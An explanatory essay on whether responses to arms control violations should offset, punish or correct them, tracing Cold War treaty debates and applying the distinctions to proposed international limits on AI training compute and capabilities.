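# Offsetting or Punishing Arms Control Violations, from Cold War Treaties to AI Limits

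## What a response to an arms control violation can be for

In an arms control agreement, each state limits the weapons it builds, tests or deploys on the condition that the others do the same. Few such agreements have a court or police force to enforce them, so when one party breaks the terms, the others must decide how to respond. From about 1960 to the end of the Cold War, American officials and strategists disagreed over what a response should achieve. The same disagreement now bears on proposals to limit the training of advanced AI systems.

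Suppose a treaty limits two states to 40 missile submarines each, so a state at the limit must scrap an old submarine whenever it launches a new one. One state launches a new submarine without scraping an old one, and now has 41. The injured state could keep one old submarine that it was due to scrap, so that both sides have 41. It could instead do something that hurts the violator more than the extra submarine helps it, such as keeping five old submarines or cutting off grain the violator needs, so that leaders there and elsewhere conclude that cheating is not worth the risk. Or it could stop scrapping submarines and announce that it will start again as soon as the violator returns to 40.

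Keeping the sides level at 41 is an *offsetting response*, which cancels the advantage the violator gained. Here the injured state offsets by *matching*, or doing the same forbidden thing to the same extent, though it could also offset with something different, such as better submarine-hunting aircraft. Making the violator regret the violation is a *punitive response*, which leaves it worse off than if it had complied and so deters it and others from cheating. The offer to resume scrapping is a *corrective response*, which is meant to get the violator to undo the violation and return to compliance, and ends when it does.

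Fred Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, separated measures that restore a situation from measures that go further, but his baseline was the situation that would have existed without any agreement. An injured state that needs only one submarine to cancel this breach might have built 50 without a treaty, so restoring that situation could go far beyond offsetting the breach.

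### Four tests

Four questions separate the purposes: what sets the size of the response, what proof it requires, when it ends, and what counts as success.

| | Offsetting | Punitive | Corrective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | The violator's gain | The loss that would deter cheating | The pressure that would end the breach |
| Proof | A sound estimate of the gain | Evidence of who broke the rule, and whether on purpose | Enough detail to name what the violator must undo, and a way to check that it has |
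| End | When the gain is gone | When the violator has paid the penalty | When the violator complies again |
| Success | The balance is as it would have been | Cheating has cost more than it brought, and others take note | The violation is over and the agreement holds |

The size of response that each purpose requires differs most clearly when a breach brings no military advantage. Suppose the forty-first submarine is a hulk that cannot dive. It is not a *militarily significant violation*, meaning one large enough to change the military balance or the outcome of a conflict, so it matters only politically or legally and leaves nothing to offset. A government that wants to deter may still want a stiff penalty, on the view that a state that gets away with a hulk will try a working submarine next. The penalty also has to grow as detection becomes less likely, because a state that expects to escape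 notice discounts the penalty. The pressure needed to make the violator correct the breach depends on how badly its leaders want to keep the submarine and how much backing down would hurt them at home.

The phrase "proportionate response" is therefore ambiguous. A government may scale its response to the violator's gain, the gravity of the breach, or the pressure needed to end it, and these can lead to responses of very different sizes for the same violation. Until the government specifies which it means, neither the violator nor the government's own public can tell how large a proportionate response will be.

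How much proof a state needs before responding depends partly on the harm a mistake would do. An injured state that offsets by buying more submarine-hunting aircraft, which the treaty allows, loses only money if the suspected boat turns out not to exist. If it offsets by matching the suspected violation, a false alarm makes it the violator. Either way, it most needs to know how much the other side has gained, and an accidental breach can shift the balance as much as a deliberate one. Punishment requires more certainty about blame, because a state penalized for something it did not do learns that compliance is no protection, and allies asked to join an embargo will want evidence they can defend in public. A corrective response requires less certainty about motive, since the violator can fix the problem while insisting that it was a misunderstanding, but it does require inspection to confirm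 that the boat is gone.

When a response should end depends on its aim. An offset should last as long as the violator's advantage does. For a submarine, that may be until it is scrapped; for knowledge gained in a forbidden weapons test, it may be indefinitely. A penalty should outlast the violation. If the injured state lifted it as soon as the violator stopped, a state could cheat until caught, then stop and keep whatever it had gained. A corrective response should end when the violation does, because the violator has a reason to give way only if it believes that doing so will bring relief.

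A response can succeed by one standard and fail by another. If both sides have 41 boats, the offset has restored the balance, but both now exceed the treaty limit of 40. A penalty may frighten every other state into compliance while the original violator accepts the penalty and keeps its extra boat. A corrective response may get the boat scrapped, but only after the violator has used it for three years. Success at deterrence is also the hardest to observe, because the evidence for it is cheating that never took place.

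### Purpose and means

The same measure can serve any of these purposes. An old submarine that the injured state keeps in service offsets the breach if it is worth about as much in war as the violator's extra boat and stays in service only as long as that boat does. It punishes the violator if the injured state keeps it for ten years whatever the violator does, because a violator that scraps its extra boat then has 40 boats against 41, a worse position than if it had complied. It puts pressure on the violator to comply if the injured state publicly promises to scrap it once the violator scraps the extra boat. These responses differ in how many boats the injured state keeps, what conditions it announces, and when it scraps the boats. President Ronald Reagan faced nearly this choice in June 1985, when he had to decide whether to dismantle an old missile submarine to stay within SALT II, a treaty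 whose limits he accused the Soviet Union of breaking.

Economic measures can also serve different purposes, although people tend to call any sanction a punishment. A ban on selling computer chips to a violator can offset a breach if it slows the violator's next project by about as much as the breach sped up the last one. The ban is a punishment if it runs for a fixed term whatever the violator does, and a corrective measure if the seller offers to lift it on stated conditions.

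A government may well want two of these things at once, and a single measure can serve both until the violator backs down. Suppose it scraps the extra submarine. A government that wanted compliance must then scrap its own old boat, or nobody will believe its next offer. If it wanted to deter violations, it has a reason to keep the boat, because a violator that gets full relief on stopping has lost very little. A government that has not chosen between these aims by then will have to choose in a hurry, probably with its own officials divided and the violator accusing it of bad faith.

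### Compute limits and capability limits

A treaty on AI would limit *training compute*, which is much less visible than a submarine. To *train* a modern AI model, a computer runs through a vast body of text or other data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, step by step until its outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For language models, a common rule of thumb is six operations for every parameter and every token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model with 70 billion parameters that trains on 2.4 trillion tokens therefore uses about 10^24 operations. Because this is a total and not a speed, a developer can reach the same figure with many chips in a short time or with few chips over a long one.

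A *compute limit* is an agreed ceiling on the compute used to train any one model. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, set out a detailed example in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would monitor training runs from 10^22 operations upwards and forbid any above 10^24. The ceiling is low because the agreement is meant to stop all work that advances the frontier of general AI. By public estimates, training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about twenty times as much compute as the ceiling would allow.

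Counting operations is attractive because they require hardware, which inspectors can find. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and MIRI proposes that states gather them into declared data centres, with no more than the equivalent of 16 H100s in any unmonitored facility. Sixteen H100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022, cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a plausible rate in training, the 16 would pass the monitoring threshold in under three weeks but need about five years to reach the ceiling of 10^24. A hidden facility of the permitted size could train small models, but it would be a very slow way to break the ceiling. A compute limit cannot measure what the finished model can do, which is what worries people. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same number of operations, so a ceiling that holds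 models to a safe level in one year may not do so a few years later.

A *capability limit* targets that directly by capping what a model can do, as measured by tests, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. The parties might forbid any model that can carry out AI research without human help, for example, or that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. But capability is hard to measure. Inspectors can test a model only once some version of it exists, a low score may reflect a weak test or a developer who held the model back, and the two sides can disagree about whether the same results show a breach. A developer can also exceed the limit by accident, because nobody can predict exactly what a training run will produce. An accidental *overrun* (a training run that exceeds an agreed limit of either kind) is less plausible under a compute limit, because the developer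 can calculate the total before training starts. This difference matters considerably to a government that wants to punish a breach, because it needs to know whether the breach was deliberate.

### Where the United States and China stand

No binding limit of either kind is in force between the two leading AI powers, as far as the public record shows. They have only arrangements for talking. Hours before the White House published the results of the September 2026 summit in Washington, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, wrote that it had ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House fact sheet, quoted in IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" ("super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI), with the next exchange due by November,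 and a channel between the two governments for AI incidents. Neither is a promise to refrain from anything. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

The US and China made a little more progress in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on the 10th that the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen the following week, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*,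 2026). Bessent then announced that the leaders had agreed on one point of substance, that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. This rule covers the use of AI but not its training. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the rule would work. As of early December, the next opportunity for a firmer agreement is the G20 summit in Miami in the middle of the month.

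Prospects for a training limit look poor in the short run. Analysts interviewed by ABC News for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought substantial cooperation was unlikely soon because the US and Chinese governments both regard AI as a main field of economic and military competition. They said modest steps might lead to more. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both announced slowdowns that September, but a company's slowdown creates no obligation between states, and the company can reverse it without violating anything.

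The competition also affects what responses would be available in future. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese users rent in data centres abroad (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). It did so without a treaty in place or a violation to respond to. If the two countries later agreed on a ceiling, the United States could threaten to withhold only the chips it was still willing to sell. An agreement might therefore have to restore some of that trade before a threat to cut it would be very effective.

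### States A and B

Suppose states A and B have accepted MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations per training run, and B completes a run of 5 × 10^24. The run would take about two weeks on 10,000 chips as fast as the H100. A submarine takes years to build and is hard to hide, but state A might not learn of B's run until the model is finished.

A could match B by training a model of the same size. It could bar B from buying advanced chips for three years, whatever B did next. Or it could stop observing the ceiling and offer to resume once B had deleted the model and let inspectors confirm the deletion.

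A knows that B used exactly five times the permitted compute, but it can infer very little from that about what B gained. B may have spent the extra operations on a larger model, on more data or on a run that went badly. Its total is still less than the compute that was used to train GPT-4, though developers now get more out of each operation than they did in 2023. A can demand that B delete the model with only the operation count and a way to inspect, but before it can cancel B's advantage, it must find out what the model can do.

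## The case for offsetting the violator's gain

American officials in the Cold War also had to estimate what a rival had gained by cheating, though they could at least count and measure missiles. Those who favoured offsetting reasoned that a state signs an arms control agreement because it expects to be safer. If the other side cheats and the injured state restores its own safety, it has what it signed for. It may be angry and trust the violator less, but on this view neither is a reason to do more. Doing more could end an agreement that still makes it safer.

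The argument is most persuasive when arsenals are large. One submarine over a limit of 40 adds 2.5 per cent to a fleet, while one over a limit of two adds 50 per cent. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, made a similar point about inspection in 1961. He thought that two heavily armed states could begin to disarm with fairly light inspection, because each would keep so powerful a force that cheating on a small first cut would hardly matter. Inspection would have to become stricter as the arsenals shrank. The American physicist Allan Krass recounted Wiesner's argument in *The politics of verification*, a chapter of his 1985 book for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

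### Detecting a violation in time to respond

From the 1970s, American officials judged treaties by a standard based on the same idea. They accepted that no inspection could catch every violation. According to Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, officials wanted to be able to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset any risk to security.

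Compliance then depends on whether the injured state can notice a violation, agree on a response and put it in place before the violator turns its breach into a dangerous advantage. Suppose a violator needs six years to build enough extra submarines to matter. If the injured state takes two years to notice, one to agree on a response and four to build it, it is a year late. It could make up the year by using better satellites, deciding faster or preparing part of the response beforehand.

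Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, defended SALT II on these grounds in 1979. He called verification "adequate" if the United States could identify an evasion large enough to pose a significant risk "in time to mount a sufficient response". The Congressional Research Service (1982), citing his July 1979 Senate testimony, noted that specialists avoided the word "verifiability" because it implied a certainty nobody could attain. They instead rated adequacy by levels of confidence, from high to very low.

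Brown had already had to apply the test to a difficult case, the recent loss of two listening posts in Iran that the United States had used to follow Soviet missile tests. The New York Times reported in April 1979 that he expected to need about a year to regain adequate monitoring, whereas the Soviet Union would need a "period of years" to complete work that might violate the treaty. On those figures, the United States could tolerate the gap in monitoring. Senator John Glenn, whose vote the administration wanted, was still worried about the lost posts. Brown answered, as quoted in Time's *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact*, that no "significant violation" could escape detection, which left open whether smaller violations could.

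Paul Nitze, who had been a leading critic of SALT II, used a very similar test to defend the INF Treaty in 1988, when he was President Reagan's arms control adviser. The treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress* quotes Nitze's definition of "effective" verification. If the Soviet Union exceeded the treaty's limits in any militarily significant way, the United States would detect the violation soon enough to respond and so "deny the other side the benefit of the violation". According to Belcher's *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented* (1988), Nitze told senators that the Soviet Union could hide some missiles in its territory, but could keep a militarily significant force hidden only at great cost and risk.

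Brown's definition requires the response to keep the United States safe, while Nitze's requires it to deny the violator any gain from cheating. Suppose the Soviet Union secretly added enough missiles to threaten some American bombers on their runways, while American submarines could still retaliate with devastating force. Brown could have called a modest response sufficient. Nitze, if he judged the missiles significant, would have had to cancel the advantage they gave, perhaps by dispersing the bombers. His definition is the purer statement of offsetting because it bases the size of the response on the violator's gain. Neither definition requires the violator to end up worse off than if it had complied.

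The change from "adequate" to "effective" verification also mattered to the Reagan administration. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* describes "effective" as a stricter test, with more emphasis on on-site inspection, which the administration adopted after concluding that SALT II's provisions fell short. The underlying idea of timely detection survived this change and outlasted the Cold War. *New START Verification* (Thielmann 2010) applies it to that year's strategic arms treaty, and American officials again spoke of denying Russia a military advantage when it broke the INF Treaty.

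### The safeguards of 1963

A state can respond to a violation fastest if it prepares before anyone cheats. In August 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, made such preparations a condition of supporting the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Under that treaty the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

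The Chiefs had in mind the end of the informal moratorium under which the three countries had stopped testing in 1958. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 and set off more than 50 explosions in about two months, including the largest in history. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks but did not begin a new atmospheric series until the following April. Although no treaty had forbidden the Soviet tests, the episode had shown how far a country could get ahead while its rival was still preparing to respond.

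The Chiefs set out four safeguards:

- *A comprehensive and continuing programme of underground tests.* The treaty allowed these, and American designers could keep learning from them whatever the Soviet Union learned from forbidden tests elsewhere.
- *Modern weapons laboratories, with enough worthwhile research to attract and keep good scientists.* A country whose designers had drifted into other work might need years to answer a surprise.
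- *The facilities and resources to resume atmospheric tests promptly.* The United States would use them if the Soviet Union abandoned the treaty or if national security otherwise required it.
- *Better means of detecting forbidden tests and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.* Earlier warning would leave more time for everything else.

Underground tests and well-staffed laboratories would offset a secret gain by different means, which the treaty allowed. The United States would also stay ready to match a violation with atmospheric tests of its own, but it would conduct them only after the other side or some other danger had made the ban worthless. Kennedy gave the Senate written assurances on these safeguards, and the Senate approved the treaty that September by 80 votes to 19.

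A state that prepares an offset in advance has to pay for it whether or not anyone cheats. The United States kept facilities on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific for decades so that it could return to atmospheric testing, but it never did. The underground programme had a less obvious drawback. It made the ban acceptable to the military, but it also kept the competition in warhead design going, and the United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it.

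The military made similar demands over SALT I in 1972. A document from that debate, reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), lists what the defence secretary and the Joint Chiefs wanted in return for their support: vigorous research and development, modernisation of the forces still permitted, money for the B-1 bomber and the submarine missile programme that became Trident, and safeguards in case the agreements collapsed. The document notes an apparent inconsistency in praising the agreements as a check on the arms race while accepting them only on these terms. The answer given was that the agreements were a calculated risk, worth taking for the chance of a better one later.

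### Krass's classification

In SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, a later chapter of his book, Krass sorted violations by whether they were militarily significant and whether the government had intended them, and used this to decide how to respond. Two of the responses in his scheme rely on the Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials met privately at least twice a year to settle questions about compliance with the SALT agreements.

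| | Intentional | Accidental or unauthorised |
|---|---|---|
| **Militarily significant** | A secret attempt to gain a clear military advantage. *Response:* a major diplomatic or military initiative | Highly unlikely. *Response:* the commission, or direct contact between political leaders |
| **Not militarily significant** | A probe of the other side's intelligence or resolve. *Response:* uncertain, depending on the situation | The great majority of cases. *Response:* the commission |

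For a deliberate and significant violation, Krass would have gone well beyond restoring the balance, as far as abandoning the treaty or, if the threat was grave enough, attacking first. But he doubted that such a violation would occur between the superpowers. He considered an American scenario in which the Soviet Union hid 500 multiple-warhead missiles, each 25 to 30 metres long, in ordinary-looking buildings around the country. It would have had to assemble the missiles, warheads, crews and communications in secret over years, risking exposure at every step and nuclear retaliation at the end. Krass concluded that no responsible leader would try it. He proposed as a working rule that the more a violation matters militarily, the less likely it is to stay secret.

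The rule is less reliable for weapons that leave little to photograph. When Krass wrote, the Soviet Union was running a huge secret biological weapons programme in breach of a 1972 convention that, as Thielmann points out, had no verification provisions. Much of the work took place in institutes with a civilian cover, and Western governments learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

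A state might commit a minor violation deliberately to find out what the other side could see or how it would react. Krass thought the injured state could ignore it to protect its intelligence sources, answer firmly in private, or publish the evidence and accept worse relations. He thought it a serious mistake to make public accusations over accidents or insubordination. No government likes to admit that it has lost control of its own officials, and a public accusation encourages it to defend them when it might have quietly corrected them. He cited an unintended American breach, revealed in 1975, in which CIA researchers had kept samples of biological toxins that President Nixon had ordered destroyed.

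Krass argued against also counting violations that matter only politically. He accepted that a single extra missile could raise doubts about a rival's intentions, but he thought nobody could set a stable threshold for political significance, because it depends so much on what leaders choose to make of an incident. In SIPRI's *Conclusion*, he noted that the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations reported excellent compliance with SALT, while the Reagan administration rejected the agreements on the same evidence. He contrasted this with the Rush-Bagot agreement, which has restricted warships on the Great Lakes since 1818. Both sides broke it repeatedly, sometimes in ways that people at the time judged militarily significant. It survived because the United States and Canada had good relations and both wanted to keep it. He concluded that timely detection of militarily significant violations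 was the only standard that could keep a verification system workable.

Military significance is not a very stable criterion either. As Krass admitted, it requires agreement on military doctrine, which did not exist between the superpowers or even within the United States. In 1976 Nitze was warning of an "impending strategic imbalance" as a member of Team B, a group of outsiders President Ford had invited to challenge the CIA's estimates. Someone who believed him might have found a modest Soviet violation alarming, while a follower of Brown might have dismissed it. Still, they would have been arguing about warheads, accuracy and targets. Evidence can sometimes settle such arguments, but it is hard to imagine evidence that would settle how insulted a country should feel. On questions such as missile accuracy, Thielmann judges that later evidence supported the CIA's estimates over Team B's.

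### Late, expensive or no response at all

The standard depends on detection, which failed in the case of the Soviet SS-23 missile. The INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy its SS-23s by November 1989. Early in 1990 the East German government announced that it was eliminating some of its own, and the United States learned that three Soviet allies had the missiles. Hafemeister puts the allies' total at 72, compared with 239 that the Soviet Union had declared and destroyed. The Soviet government said it had handed over the allies' missiles before the treaty took effect. American officials found that the Soviet government had negotiated in bad faith and had probably violated the treaty's rules on elimination.

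U.S. officials built nothing in response. They pressed for the missiles to be destroyed but did not delay START, the larger treaty that came next, to get this done. That response made sense for anyone concerned with the balance, since the Soviet Union had by then destroyed 1,846 missiles under the INF Treaty and was losing control of the allies concerned. But the case exposes a weakness in the standard. If officials can decide afterward that whatever they missed was insignificant, they can never break their promise to detect everything significant. They need to say beforehand how many missiles would be significant.

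An offset also costs the victim money. That may be tolerable if the violator has spent as much on cheating, but often it has spent less. If a country must spend three dollars to offset each dollar its rival spends on forbidden weapons, the rival can wear the country down by cheating openly and inviting a response. Nitze applied a related standard to missile defences in 1985, when he said that adding to them had to cost less than adding the weapons needed to overcome them.

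A government may also present something it already planned to do as an offset. The United States was already developing the B-1 and the future Trident system when the Joint Chiefs made them conditions of SALT I. Both programmes were useful insurance against a collapse of the agreements, but they could not later have counted as a response to a Soviet violation, because the United States would have had them even if the Soviet Union had complied. To cancel a violator's gain, the injured state must do more than it had planned, or act sooner.

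The most common complaint about offsetting is that it leaves small violations unanswered. Podvig and Woolf give the example of a radar that the Soviet Union built near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. Its location broke the ABM Treaty, the 1972 agreement limiting missile defences, but the radar was unsuitable for directing such defences. The United States therefore had no benefit to deny, and a strict offsetting policy would have called for no response. Podvig and Woolf still find it understandable that Washington pursued the matter hard, because the violation raised legitimate questions about whether the Soviet Union was keeping its other commitments.

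Small violations can also add up. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) warned of incremental violations that could alter the military balance. A state that adds one submarine a year to its permitted 40 may not cause alarm in any single year, but after eight years it exceeds its limit by a fifth. An offsetting policy can account for this if officials keep a running total. Secretary of State James Baker made roughly that change when he defended START in 1992. According to Hafemeister, he repeated Nitze's definition and added that verification should also reveal "patterns of marginal violations" that posed no immediate risk.

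Most minor breaches of the INF Treaty drew a diplomatic response rather than a military one. The Soviet Union reported nearly 200 journeys in which it had moved missiles on their launchers, which the treaty permitted only at certain facilities. It changed the practice after talks in the treaty's commission. For ten days in March 1990, it refused to let American inspectors X-ray missiles leaving its factory at Votkinsk because it objected to their procedures. It relented once the Americans modified the procedures. Building weapons in response to either breach would have been absurd. Consultation can therefore handle many of the violations for which offsetting is unsuitable, provided the other side wants the treaty to work.

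### Acting on uncertain evidence

The best argument for offsetting is that a state can do it before it is sure who broke the rule or why. If the suspicion is wrong, a lawful offset wastes little except money.

Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 10 if the suspected violation is real. It is worth taking if the chance of a violation is above 10 per cent. Now suppose a penalty also costs 1 and brings a benefit of 10 if the state is guilty, but does 20 units of damage if the state is innocent, because it wrecks a treaty that was working. The penalty is worth imposing only if the chance of guilt is above 70 per cent. These figures are invented, but the threshold for a penalty will be higher whenever a mistaken penalty does much more damage than an unnecessary precaution.

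American officials faced this kind of uncertainty over underground tests. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited them to 150 kilotons, and seismologists estimated the size of Soviet explosions from the shock waves. The waves travelled differently through the rock at the Soviet site than in Nevada, so analysts had to correct for the difference. If they corrected too little, Soviet tests looked bigger than they were. Hafemeister, who led the State Department's technical work on testing in 1987, recalls that six agencies split evenly over whether the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit. Reagan sided with those who thought it had and charged the Soviet Union with a "likely" violation. Scientists took direct measurements at the Soviet site in 1988, and President George H. W. Bush withdrew the charge in 1990.

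A serious penalty in 1987 would have rested on evidence the United States later abandoned, while spending the same three years improving its seismometers and adjusting its own tests within the limit would have cost it some money. The accusation alone may have done damage. Krass argued that when two states already distrust each other, a charge based on ambiguous evidence leaves a taint even after it proves false.

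A state that offsets quietly can also protect its intelligence sources. When American officials complained that the Soviet Union was encrypting data from its missile tests, Soviet officials asked exactly which data they needed. Krass reported that the Americans were reluctant to reply because the answer would have shown how they collected the information and where their coverage was weak. A government that adjusts its own forces does not have to answer such questions, though it may have trouble explaining to voters why it seems to be doing nothing.

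Finally, an offset gives the rival less reason to escalate than a penalty does. A violator whose gain disappears is no worse off than if it had complied. It may still feel threatened if it thinks it did comply, or if the injured state overcompensates out of caution, but a moderate excess tends to shrink to nothing over successive responses. Suppose one side adds 100 forbidden warheads and the other answers with 120. The first is now 20 behind, and if it also builds a fifth more than it needs to catch up, it adds 24 and leads by only 4. If each side instead builds twice what it needs, the second answers with 200 and leads by 100, the first builds another 200, and the race never ends. Military planners who assume the worst about a rival's gain can easily push a response towards the larger figure.

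## The case for punishing the violator

An offset that works perfectly leaves a violator where it would have been if it had complied. Critics of offsetting consider this its main fault, because a government that cannot lose by cheating may as well try. Fred Iklé made this argument in 1960, before the United States and the Soviet Union had signed any treaty limiting their nuclear arsenals. He worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, while American, British and Soviet negotiators in Geneva discussed a nuclear test ban. Most experts who followed those talks were preoccupied with how to detect violations, including how small an explosion seismometers could pick up.

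Iklé thought that even a high risk of detection would not deter a government unless it feared the consequences would outweigh its gains. He examined four consequences: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, and military and political measures that went further. In January 1961 he took the argument to a wider audience in a Foreign Affairs article, "After Detection—What?"

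### Why restoration deters poorly

Roberts (2001) returned to Iklé's article forty years later in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* Iklé expected little from world opinion, partly because "memory is so short", and events soon supported him. The Soviet Union ended the nuclear test moratorium in September 1961, as the leaders of 25 nonaligned countries were opening a conference in Belgrade. Their final declaration called for a test ban but did not condemn the Soviet Union.

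Iklé saw more value in political and economic sanctions, but he had reservations. He expected them to affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones, so they would work best on the states least likely to cheat. He also doubted that the injured country would keep them up, since they might interfere with policies that seemed more important than answering a past violation. International organisations could help sustain the pressure, but a violator could exploit those organisations' weaknesses. He concluded that such sanctions were unlikely to work without military measures behind them.

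Military measures that only restored the situation would not deter much either. Iklé summed up the cheater's view of them as "heads you lose, tails we're even". If nobody notices the violation, the violator keeps its advantage. If the injured state notices and restores its own position, the violator is back where it started, and if the injured state cannot agree on a response, the violator is still ahead.

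Whether the violator comes out even depends on how much it valued the agreement. Restoration in Iklé's sense returns both sides to a world without limits, so a state that wanted the other side's restraint loses it. Suppose a test ban spares the Soviet Union from having to match 20 American tests a year, and it secretly carries out two tests. If the United States goes back to 20 a year, the Soviet Union may have lost far more than its two tests were worth, even though nobody set out to punish it. "Tails we're even" applies better to a state that never cared about the limits, or to one that expects the injured state to cancel the gain and otherwise keep to the agreement. Paul Nitze later described the American approach to the INF Treaty in roughly this second way.

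### The double sacrifice

Iklé wanted the injured state to go beyond restoration. He argued that a violation should be taken as proof that the violator did not have peaceful intentions. The injured state would then stop relying on negotiated limits for its safety and spend more on its armed forces. He did not propose an attack, because the prospect of nuclear retaliation ruled it out. A government thinking of cheating would have to weigh a short-term gain against the possibility of falling behind for many years.

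Iklé thus had two reasons for a large response: deterrence, which requires that the violator lose by cheating, and precaution. A forbidden test might improve a warhead only slightly, but if it shows that the rival's leaders lied for three years, it casts doubt on all their other promises, and the injured state may need larger forces whether or not they deter anyone. If a disobedient general turned out to be responsible for the test, the reason for precaution would mostly disappear, but a government interested in deterrence might still want a penalty to discourage other states from blaming their generals for violations.

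The drawback of punishment is that it also burdens the state that imposes it. Iklé wrote that those who wanted to prevent violations must show an "evident determination to make a double sacrifice", by being ready to spend more on defence and to risk a more intense military competition. An offset also costs money, but it restores the security the injured state lost. Part of what that state spends on a penalty serves only to hurt the violator and warn others.

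This makes the threat difficult to believe. Before a violation, a government gains by promising a severe response, because it never has to carry out the promise if the threat works. After a violation, it has to pay for the response. Opponents will point out that an extra $5 billion a year will not undo a forbidden test, and that most of the benefit, if there is one, will go to later governments that face fewer violations. A rival that foresees this argument may discount the threat from the start. According to Roberts, Iklé also expected people who feared nuclear war to resist any military response because it might bring war closer.

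Iklé was pessimistic about whether democracies would make the sacrifice. Senator Malcolm Wallop, a Wyoming Republican, restated his reasons in a 1983 article, and William Clark, Reagan's national security adviser, passed it to the president that October. The article and Clark's covering note are in the Reagan Library's *Soviet Arms Control Compliance and US Policy* (1983). Wallop listed four obstacles:

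- *Evidence.* Unless the violator confesses, politicians may doubt that they can convince the public, and those who staked their reputations on the treaty would rather not try.
- *The need for a new policy.* A leader who announces a violation has to propose something to make up for it, which will be more expensive and more frightening than carrying on.
- *Timing.* While negotiations continue, it is never a good moment to accuse the other side of bad faith.
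- *Allies.* Each member of an alliance can find in the others a reason not to press the matter.

Iklé illustrated the second obstacle with Stanley Baldwin, the British prime minister, who admitted that he had not acknowledged that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles because he feared losing an election.

All four obstacles affect punishment more than offsetting. A government can often strengthen its forces without accusing anyone, whereas a penalty will deter other states only if they know what it is for. Wallop was less interested in penalties than in the military balance. He complained that senators were arguing over whether Soviet crews could legally practise reloading missile silos, when what mattered was that the Soviet Union might be able to fire many more missiles than American planners had assumed. He adopted Iklé's diagnosis, but he wanted to judge Soviet weapons by the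 danger they posed, whatever the treaties said about them, which is closer to offsetting than to punishment.

### Reagan's three aims

By then Iklé could act on his own advice. He had run the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in the 1970s, and according to the State Department's *Persons*, a list of officials of the period, he was under secretary of defense for policy until February 1988. He was therefore the senior policy official under Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger when the administration argued over Soviet violations in 1985.

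On 10 June 1985, Reagan announced that he would dismantle an old missile submarine when a new Trident submarine went to sea, to stay within the SALT II limits (Reagan Library, 1985). But he refused to accept a "double standard" under which only the United States complied, and he called for "appropriate and proportionate responses" to Soviet violations. These responses were meant to protect American security, give the Soviet Union incentives to correct its violations, and show that violations "entail real costs".

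Those are, in order, the offsetting, corrective and punitive purposes. Reagan did not rank them or say what a response should be proportionate to. This was probably convenient, since officials who disagreed about the purpose could all support the sentence. But the Pentagon then had to work out how large a response he wanted and what would end it.

Reagan was more specific when he distinguished violations the Soviet Union could correct from those it could not. SALT II allowed each side one new type of intercontinental missile. The Soviet Union was already testing the SS-24 as its new type, and the administration counted the smaller, mobile SS-25 as an illegal second one. The Soviet government maintained that the SS-25 was a permitted modernisation of an older missile. Reagan called this violation inherently irreversible and reserved the right to respond in proportion, mentioning Midgetman,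 a small American missile then in development. The United States had already used its own allowance on the MX missile, so Midgetman would have been a second new type, closely matching the Soviet violation.

Reagan offered the Soviet Union more time to correct the violations it still could. Meanwhile, he told the Defense Department to identify additions to American forces that would respond to any violations left uncorrected and hedge against their military consequences. He would decide case by case whether to stay within the SALT limits as later submarines and bombers came into service.

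The United States would therefore offset irreversible violations, and reversible ones after a grace period. Reagan did not say which violations would bring the "real costs". An advocate of punishment would have wanted them above all for the irreversible ones. A cheater has good reason to hurry if it will face pressure to back down while it still can, but only an equivalent American missile once it has finished its own. It is also doubtful that the SS-25 violation was irreversible. The Soviet Union could not have unlearned what it learned from its tests, but it could have stopped deploying the missile and destroyed those it had built.

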